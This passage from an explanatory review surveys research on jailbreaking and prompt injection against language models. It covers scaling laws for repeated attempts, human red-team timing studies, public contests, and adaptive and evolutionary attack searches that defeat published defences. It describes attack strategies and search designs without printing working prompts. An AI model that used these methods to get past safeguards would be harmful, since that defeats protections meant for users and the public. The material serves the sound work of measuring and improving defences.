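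The average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts only if enough goals have success probabilities p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b exactly when the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). For example, if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the failures. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between a power-law spread of difficulties and a power law in attempts.

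Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. The earlier jailbreak project had broken it on every request within the limit, so the data contained no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate. The jailbreak data also have a weakness, because the researchers stopped working on a request once they succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is why two ways of estimating b agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics.

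Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the averages do not follow a clean power law. In his model, difficulty has a roughly log-normal spread, which leaves fewer extremely hard goals than a power law would. The exponent then rises slowly as attempts accumulate, so a forecast that holds it fixed would eventually underestimate the attacker's success. Some researchers had reported that success speeds up sharply after very many attempts, which Biroli attributes to small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest goal, and once only a few goals remain unachieved, the average behaves much like the curve for one of them.

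Biroli's model, fitted to results from up to 100 variations of each request, predicted success rates at 10,000 variations. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to their internal representation of a request, which a chat user can't do. A smaller test that changed characters in the request supported the same structure. The model doesn't cover attacks that use the result of one attempt to design the next.

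### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

Developers can use these curves to estimate what would happen with more attempts than they can run. But if they simply insert each goal's success rate from a small test into 1 − (1 − p)^n, a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a predicted probability of zero, however large n is.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a smooth distribution to the success rates of all the goals together. The fit allows for goals that are merely too hard to have succeeded yet. It supplies an exponent α, and the forecast for N attempts is then:

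**success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α**

If 60% of goals have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts for twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 93%, their forecast was 89% and the obvious method's was 77%. They found that one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can rank attacks in the wrong order.

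*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a distribution to successes and failures, but varies the number of test attempts across problems. Its estimates were at least as good as the alternatives in every setting tested.

A developer may also want to know how likely the riskiest request is to produce unwanted behaviour when millions of people send different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. They take the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and fit a straight line relating a transformed version of these probabilities to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

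The researchers tested this mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method based on the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

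Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled full replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would work in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful reply across many requests could be high even when no single request was likely to produce one. This is still blind repetition, but with a different p for each request. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set and drew requests from the same source. They did not model users who change their requests in response to the replies, so the forecasts leave out the selection and rewriting that could make a person's search much faster.

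## How long do people take to find failures in practice?

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their success curves to attempts by scripts, which can make thousands overnight. A person usually runs out of time before making that many. Before 2024, researchers had timed paid testers to see whether retraining made a model harder to break. In 2024 Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, timed red-teamers against four recent defences.

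### Half an hour per tester

For the Scale AI study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to elicit 240 harmful behaviours taken from HarmBench, a public test set. Most had attacked at least three leading language models before those models were released. They worked through a chat interface, couldn't see the model's probabilities or internal states, and could choose between three temperature settings. They could send any number of messages, but each tester had to stop after 30 minutes.

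All four defences protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand interference with its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

Up to three people tried each behaviour. If the first got only a partial answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier work. A reviewer checked every full success, and a third person tried the behaviour if the reviewer rejected it. GPT-4o then screened the approved cases and rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence.

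| Defence | Behaviours broken by people | Behaviours broken by any of six automated attacks | Average minutes per successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | Not tested | 16.5 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 |

On the three open defences, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. CYGNET is a closed product, so Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on it. Its developers reported that several such attacks never succeeded, though possibly under a different system prompt.

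Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. The automated attacks had only one turn, although two of them could use the model's internals. People had as many turns as they could fit into half an hour, and 91.6% of their successes took more than one. The human attackers also cost orders of magnitude more than the software. The study therefore shows that single-turn tests had greatly overstated how safe these defences were, but it doesn't show how people would compare with an automated attacker that had the same number of turns.

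The published collection of successful attacks contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about five prompts per conversation. Some of the attacks come from a separate experiment on biology. A tester who abandoned one conversation and started another would have sent more prompts than the successful conversation contains.

The testers' comments describe the outer loop. RR made the model produce gibberish when a reply touched on forbidden material, and one such reply usually made the rest of the conversation unusable. One tester asked simple questions to learn which words triggered the gibberish, then started a new conversation and avoided them. With DERTA, testers could often get the model to comply after a refusal, and they broke it more often than any other defence.

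### What the averages leave out

The average times cover only successful attacks, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per attempt. A behaviour that would have taken three hours to elicit therefore counts as a failed attack and doesn't affect the average. This is why RR looks quick to break, at 13.9 minutes, even though almost half of the attacks on it failed.

A rough correction is to include the time testers spent on unsuccessful attempts. If one person tried each behaviour and every unsuccessful attempt took the full 30 minutes, 100 behaviours against RR would take about 2,170 minutes and yield 52 successes, or 42 minutes per success. The same calculation gives 29 minutes for CYGNET, 27 for LAT and 17 for DERTA. The order by time now matches the order by success rate, which it didn't before. The true figures must be somewhat higher, because a second or third tester also spent time on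 some behaviours.

Even the corrected figures don't show how long the unbroken behaviours would have held without the time limit. Some might have been broken in the thirty-first minute and others never. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a study, and they record them as having survived at least as long as they were observed. Researchers testing a safeguard could similarly report the share of behaviours still unbroken after 5, 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

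In the biology experiment, Li and colleagues asked testers to recover answers to 43 questions about biology with possible military uses from a model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove specific knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to finish within half an hour, so the researchers lifted the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of combined work. A successful attack took 20.5 minutes on average. But the success rate was lower than for any of the four other defences, which means that testers recovered at most 22 answers. They therefore worked about 11 hours or more for each success, over thirty times the reported average.

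### From minutes to hours

Defences on the leading commercial systems now take much longer to break, at least for some kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This is a harder goal than the one Scale AI set, because a single technique has to work across a range of forbidden requests and extract answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

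AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Using requests for help with biological misuse, the institute's experts took 10 minutes to break the first system and over seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours. Its experts have still found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

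The expert found and used an already public vulnerability in the first system, while the team had to invent an attack on the second, so part of the 40-fold rise in time reflects that difference in work. A developer can produce a large rise just by fixing publicly known vulnerabilities. This is still an improvement, since many would-be attackers can only copy existing attacks. But if someone publishes the seven-hour attack, the next person may need only minutes to repeat it, until the developer blocks it.

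Xander Davies says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his red team at the institute has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. The team that spent seven hours on the second system was probably more skilled than the one that spent 10 minutes on the first, so the figures probably understate how much the safeguards improved. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

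In May 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The Decoder's account of the institute's work on GPT-5.5 also gives six hours, and adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. The six-hour figure applies to the system before OpenAI updated its safeguards, which it then did several times. The institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

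The seven-hour and six-hour tests are hard to compare because one concerned biology and the other hacking, where a developer has to let through far more legitimate requests. There is also only one result for each system, so the one-hour difference could be luck. It does not establish that safeguards weakened between the tests.

Six hours of expert work can include automated prompting as well as typing. The Star describes a session in which four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own software to send thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. An hour of such work may include more attempts than a Scale AI tester could have made in a month.

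### Public trials and competitions

Testing by an expert team yields only one or two measurements per system of how long it takes to find a failure. Public trials involve many more attempts, by people of widely varying skill. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on two trials of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

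The second trial was a week-long public demonstration of a version that refused far fewer requests. Its 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is 925 hours of collective effort for each person who finished, although the average participant spent only about 11 hours. Neither figure measures how long a skilled attacker would need alone, because the four who finished presumably had more skill than most, and the total includes the hours of the other 335.

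Competitions usually count attempts instead of hours. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran had about 500 participants. Gray Swan, the security company behind CYGNET, has held 19 public challenges since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. According to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its latest challenge ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models, and the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

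The company counts each message from a user as an attempt, so these are success rates per turn. If every message had an equal and independent chance, the two rates would imply these results for a person who kept going:

| Success rate per message | After 1 message | After 10 messages | After 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 11.4% | 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

That assumption fits another set of Gray Swan's figures badly. Across 26 models, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of causing a break, a person would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one break after 11 messages. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages, yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, achieved any breaks.

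Many participants probably gave up after a few messages, while a small group sent thousands. Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that they reused what worked on other goals or models. The 2.8% is calculated across everyone's messages, so it is higher than a typical beginner's chances and probably lower than an expert's. It is still useful for ranking models if people of similar skill attacked each one with similar goals.

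### Refusal rates, money and computing time

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of attacks, separately from multi-turn ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't show how many rewrites it would take to get a refused request through.

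Tests at several attack budgets come closer to answering that. An attack budget is the amount of effort the tester allows the attacker, such as a maximum number of attempts. Bao (鲍) covers the system card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. According to Bao, both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget OpenAI tested. That consistency matters because the ranking of two models could reverse as attempts accumulate, as it did for two of the attacks that Feng and colleagues compared.

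Some figures measure the defender's effort instead of the attacker's. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single Nvidia A100 chip about 80 years. This total can't be compared with the institute's six or seven hours, because it isn't the time to a first success and no one knows how many GPU hours would match an expert's judgement.

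Money is the most promising common unit, since both testers and computers cost money. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model that they estimated would cost an attacker less than $14,000. It puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300 each.

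The $14,000 is a lower limit, like Scale AI's 30 minutes. The attack that works might cost $15,000 or $1 million. Converting between dollars and hours requires assuming a wage. At $100 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 140 hours of expert work, far more than the institute's team has needed for the systems it describes. This comparison is rough, because the tests covered different models and requests, and an attacker who works for free or for prestige has no labor cost.

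Each unit therefore supports some comparisons and not others:

| Unit | What it can compare | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per success | Defences that similar testers attacked under the same time limit | Failed attempts, and anything slower than the limit |
| Success per attempt or turn | Models in the same contest | Differences in skill, and gains from learning between attempts |
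| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Systems that the same team attacked with the same kind of request | The number of automated queries, and the time a novice would need |
| Total hours in a public trial | How much combined effort a defence withstood | How long one skilled person would need |
| Money | Attacks by people and by software, at stated prices | Unpaid effort, and costs above the tester's budget |
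| GPU hours | How extensively developers searched with similar software | Human insight, and the time to a first success |

None of these units measures how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. A technique that takes ten hours to find may only produce insults, while a quicker one might give detailed help with a weapon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would take this harm into account. It would grade jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the technique works, and how easy it is to use.

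### Why some requests take minutes and others take hours

The institute's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model, Davies says. Companies have concentrated on a narrow set of dangerous subjects, often by adding classifiers that detect only those subjects. An attacker who wants something outside that set has only the model's own training to get past. A company can therefore report strong safeguards in a system card on the same day that users post examples of abusive output from the same model.

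The number of legitimate users matters too. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block such requests strictly without many false blocks. But security professionals routinely ask how an attack on a network works, and a filter that has to allow those questions is easier to get past with a disguised request. Protection can be uneven even within one subject. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

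Differences between providers are almost as large. Davies gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. He and the institute attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in building and testing its defences, and to which products it applies them to.

A model's capability explains little of how well it resists attacks. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can also help an attacker, for example when the model understands a language that a weaker monitoring model does not.

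Access to a model's weights matters more than either factor. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, cheaply train away its refusals, and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't repair copies that people already have. The institute found failures in such models very quickly, about as quickly as in the least protected commercial systems.

The searcher's own knowledge also affects how long the search takes. The Scale AI testers were skilled at jailbreaking but struggled with specialist biology, and Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge. Someone who is good at getting replies still has trouble scoring them if they can't tell a correct protocol from a plausible mistake, while a biologist who has never attacked a model would have trouble getting the replies in the first place.

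An attacker who is willing to use any model can choose the provider whose model takes 30 minutes to break instead of five hours, as long as that model is capable enough to help. The average of all these times can therefore overstate how long an attacker needs.

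## Do people still find failures that automated search misses?

In the Scale AI trial, people broke many more behaviours than six automated attacks did, but those attacks weren't designed for the defences they faced. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues let automated attacks adapt to each defence. People still did better, and together they broke every scenario in the comparison, including about nine that the automated attack failed to break. Since then, an automated attacker trained for prompt injection has done far better at it than typical contestants. The published comparisons don't establish whether it finds everything that people find.

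### Twelve defences that looked safe

The developers of most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an adaptive attack for each defence, and these attacks succeeded at least about 90% of the time against ten of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | Over 95% |
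| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an instruction that software has tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | About 90% or more each |
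| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used each developer's own test where they could. Some rates also depend on what the attacker knew. Against MELON, the program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with a full description.

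RR, the defence that stopped most of the automated attacks in the Scale AI trial, uses the Circuit Breakers method. A year later, in a test by Nasr and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded on every behaviour. The attack had advantages a chat user lacks, including access to the target model's probabilities and the technical description of the defence. Even so, much of the human lead in 2024 probably existed because the automated attacks were weak.

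### Why fixed attacks mislead

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that testers write in advance and don't adapt to the defence. Attacks on a published list usually worked against some earlier model, and developers have had time to train against them. A defence can learn to recognise the listed attacks without learning to resist new ones, which a real attacker will try once the familiar ones are blocked.

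Results from AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks, show how large the error can be. Nasr and colleagues compared the test's standard injection with their own automated search, which could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. The table gives some results for two models.

| Model | Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success |
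|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a developer could have put a useless filter in front of that model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

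PIGuard resisted attacks better than most defenses, but it also interfered with legitimate tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the share of these tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A detector tuned to interfere less might also stop fewer attacks.

The medians include only the scenarios that the search broke, much as Scale AI's average times included only successful attacks. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search broke fewer than half of the scenarios, so the median across all of them would be more than 800 queries, not 73.5.

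### How the automated search works

The search that produced these figures is an evolutionary algorithm with three parts:

- The *controller* stores earlier attempts and decides which ones to build on. It groups them by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so that one successful style doesn't crowd out the rest.
- The *mutator* is a language model that reads some of those attempts, along with their results, and writes new ones. It produced eight candidates in each round.
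- The *scorer* runs the target system on each candidate and measures how close the attack came to its goal.

The scorer was the hardest part to design because the obvious choice, a yes or no for whether the attack worked, gives every candidate zero until one succeeds. Until then, the controller is like a user who gets only identical refusals. It can't tell which candidates came closer to working, so the search amounts to drawing them at random.

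To avoid this, Nasr and colleagues gave the mutator the target's output and had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. An attempt that the agent considered but rejected could then score higher than one it ignored, which gave the mutator a better starting point for the next round.

Partial successes were rare in the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel. Its scores stayed uniformly low at first because the defence stopped every simple attempt. Partway through training, it found a few examples that partly worked, and it then improved quickly.

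A graded score can also reward attacks that reveal little about how strong a defence is. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to keep such cases out of their results.

The quality of the rating may matter less when the attacker can also read the replies. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) kept the attacking model the same and changed the model that judged its attempts. Better judges picked out the most promising attempt more reliably. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in 25 attempts hardly changed, so the new judges had not improved the attacker's prompts.

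The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries. They suspect that running more searches in parallel would help more than making each one longer. A search that has settled on a poor idea tends to keep refining it, whereas a new run may start with a better one.

### People against the program

Nasr and colleagues compared the automated search with people on 29 scenarios that appeared in both the automated tests and their public contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each scenario combined a task, a model and a defence.

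| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |
| The two other people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% each |

The first and third rows are not directly comparable, because up to 500 people tried each scenario and a single success by any of them counted, while the program had one run. With that many people, even a small individual chance of success adds up. If each person had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one person in 100 would break it. The program's results varied a lot from run to run, so restarts would probably have helped it too.

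The comparison with individuals is fairer, but it involves only three people. The best of them beat the program by about two scenarios, which could easily be luck, and the other two people did worse than the program. Participants also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, whereas the program followed the same procedure every time.

Contestants kept trimming successful attacks to win prizes, which included $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and $8,000 for the overall winner. Each trimmed version counted as another submission. A high success rate could therefore mean the scenario was easy, or that someone had found one good attack and submitted many versions of it.

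This may help to explain why, in 17 of 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a defence in place than without it. The organisers tested five defences on six models each, running the same task with and without the defence.

| Defence and model | Success per submission without the defence | Success per submission with it |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
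| Protect AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting, Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

A filter that only blocks text can't make the same attack more likely to work, so the difference must come from who submitted attacks, what they submitted, or chance. Participants didn't know which challenges had a defence, and some may have solved one version and reused the attack on the other. MELON lowered the success rate for five of its six models, sometimes sharply, but participants still broke it 69 times. A low success rate per submission means more work for attackers, who need to succeed only once.

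The answer was yes for that program at that time, because people in the contest broke about nine scenarios that the search had missed. The contest does not establish that a typical person was better than the program, and the results for the three people who tried everything suggest otherwise.

### Has the human advantage lasted?

Automation also did better in an earlier and much larger dataset. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with hacking challenges for language models. It counts each user's work on one challenge as a single case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used automation and 47.6% of those they worked on entirely by hand.

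Users chose their own methods, though, and those who could write a script were probably more skilled and more determined. The researchers also initially labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who looked at a challenge and soon gave up would usually have counted as manual failures. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

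These users still ran the outer loop, because they wrote the scripts and decided when to change them. Later systems do more of this themselves. *AIRTBench* tests models on 70 challenges that they attack without help. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the best models solved up to 61% of the challenges and were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on some difficult ones.

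The largest reported lead for a program over people came in July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced an attacking model of the same name. OpenAI trained the model by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. On a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% looks low compared with the results of the original contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In 35% of scenarios, at least one person broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. All the others, including GPT-5.1, did worse. So unless OpenAI's copy was much harder, 13% can't be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke.

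It is more likely an average over human attacks. That would match the technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success. Nasr and colleagues counted the best result from a crowd, which favoured people. If OpenAI used an average, it instead compared a highly trained program with something close to a typical human attack.

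Averages leave out a lot in such contests because a few people do much of the best work. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models. A single participant produced all 63 successful attacks based on it. GPT-5.1 was also added to the contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model, so people had less time to learn its weaknesses.

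GPT-Red also had better information than the contestants. Before choosing the final version of an attack, it could try the attack on the target and see the full record of what the target did, the target's probabilities, and a judge's feedback. Contestants could also test attacks before submitting them, but they saw only the agent's responses.

Even with these reservations, the program's lead is large. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a general model not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without seeing how the target responded. It did considerably better when it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. In 2025, the search by Nasr and colleagues needed repeated feedback to compete with a good contestant.

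OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues reran the attacks that people had written for the earlier contest, none worked on the new model. This result also comes from a fixed attack set, since the people who wrote the attacks had no chance to adapt them to the new model. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks, and it succeeded in under 4% of attempts. This is better evidence of robustness, although GPT-5.6 had trained against that same attacker.

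Other automated systems have done well but were not compared with people. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used evolutionary search to design whole attack programs instead of single prompts. The resulting programs succeeded on 96% to 100% of harmful requests against three small open models. However, the judging model labeled as successful a quarter of the attacks that most human raters thought had failed. A program that keeps trying until the judge labels an attack successful will tend to accumulate these errors.

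In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

If more capable language models are part of the reason programs are gaining on people, those models may also be harder for people to attack. Panfilov and colleagues tested this idea with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They further trained the attacking models not to refuse, then had them use four methods that imitate human jailbreakers to try to get the targets to answer 50 harmful requests.

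Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, almost in a straight line. For most targets, success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. The researchers described this with log-odds, where the log-odds of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

**log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79**

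The constants are medians across the targets. To forecast how people would do, the researchers assumed a human score of 89.8%. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's score | Predicted success for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The table is reliable only if a test of academic knowledge measures skill at attacking, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them to be unusually cautious. People also learn from one attack to the next, which the four automated methods did not capture well.

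GPT-Red is also a problem for the formula. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, so the two should have similar general knowledge. On ten data-theft tasks, they did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the rest while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that specialised training might produce such a jump. A skilled human red-teamer may likewise be much better at attacks than you would expect from a test score.

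Results from human contests also fit the formula poorly. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and how often people broke it (r = −0.31), and with 13 models it could have been chance. The scores account for about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded, the same share that the UK institute found. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

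The studies' results may differ because they covered different ranges of model capability. Panfilov and colleagues included models from very weak to very strong, whereas the contest used mostly strong ones, where differences in safety training could easily outweigh differences in capability. Panfilov and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, while the contest involved prompt injection. Relative capability probably matters when the gap is wide, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models a person will find easier to break.

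How the attacker divides the work can also matter. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, got their best results when the target diagnosed why an attack had failed and a separate model wrote the next one. This arrangement succeeded 63.2% of the time, much more often than the methods they compared it with.

### What people may still find first

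For some time, automated attackers were much better at varying known strategies than at producing new ones. In late 2024, OpenAI described them as often repeating known strategies or producing new ones that didn't work. A year later, Nasr and colleagues looked through the successful attacks from their automated search and noticed no completely new strategy.

That had begun to change by December 2025. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company's automated attacker found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports. The attacker could read the target's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users, so an outsider with the same program might have found less.

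It is hard to tell whether people or programs found an attack first. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. The same kind of attack had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human contest. People and programs may well have discovered it independently.

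People's clearest remaining advantage is deciding what to attack. GPT-Red worked on scenarios that someone else had defined, with a stated goal and a fixed place to insert the text. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not cover. They also trained it less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, where Scale AI's testers had done so well. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) similarly distinguishes people, who can turn a description of a situation into a plan of attack, from automated agents, which need detailed instructions about methods but can work through almost any interface.

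The most useful comparison would give skilled people and a strong program the same access and budget, then list the failures that only one of them found. OpenAI's announcement gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether people broke any of the 16% of scenarios on which GPT-Red failed. Even a few such cases would be a reason to keep paying human testers.

AI developers still pay people to find failures. The prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed has returned several times in 2026, with new scenarios and newer models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest that offers large prizes for attacks on agents in the form customers use. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, supports such contests because real attackers keep looking for new methods and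 tailor them to particular targets.

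## What changes when the searcher has help from an AI or from other people?

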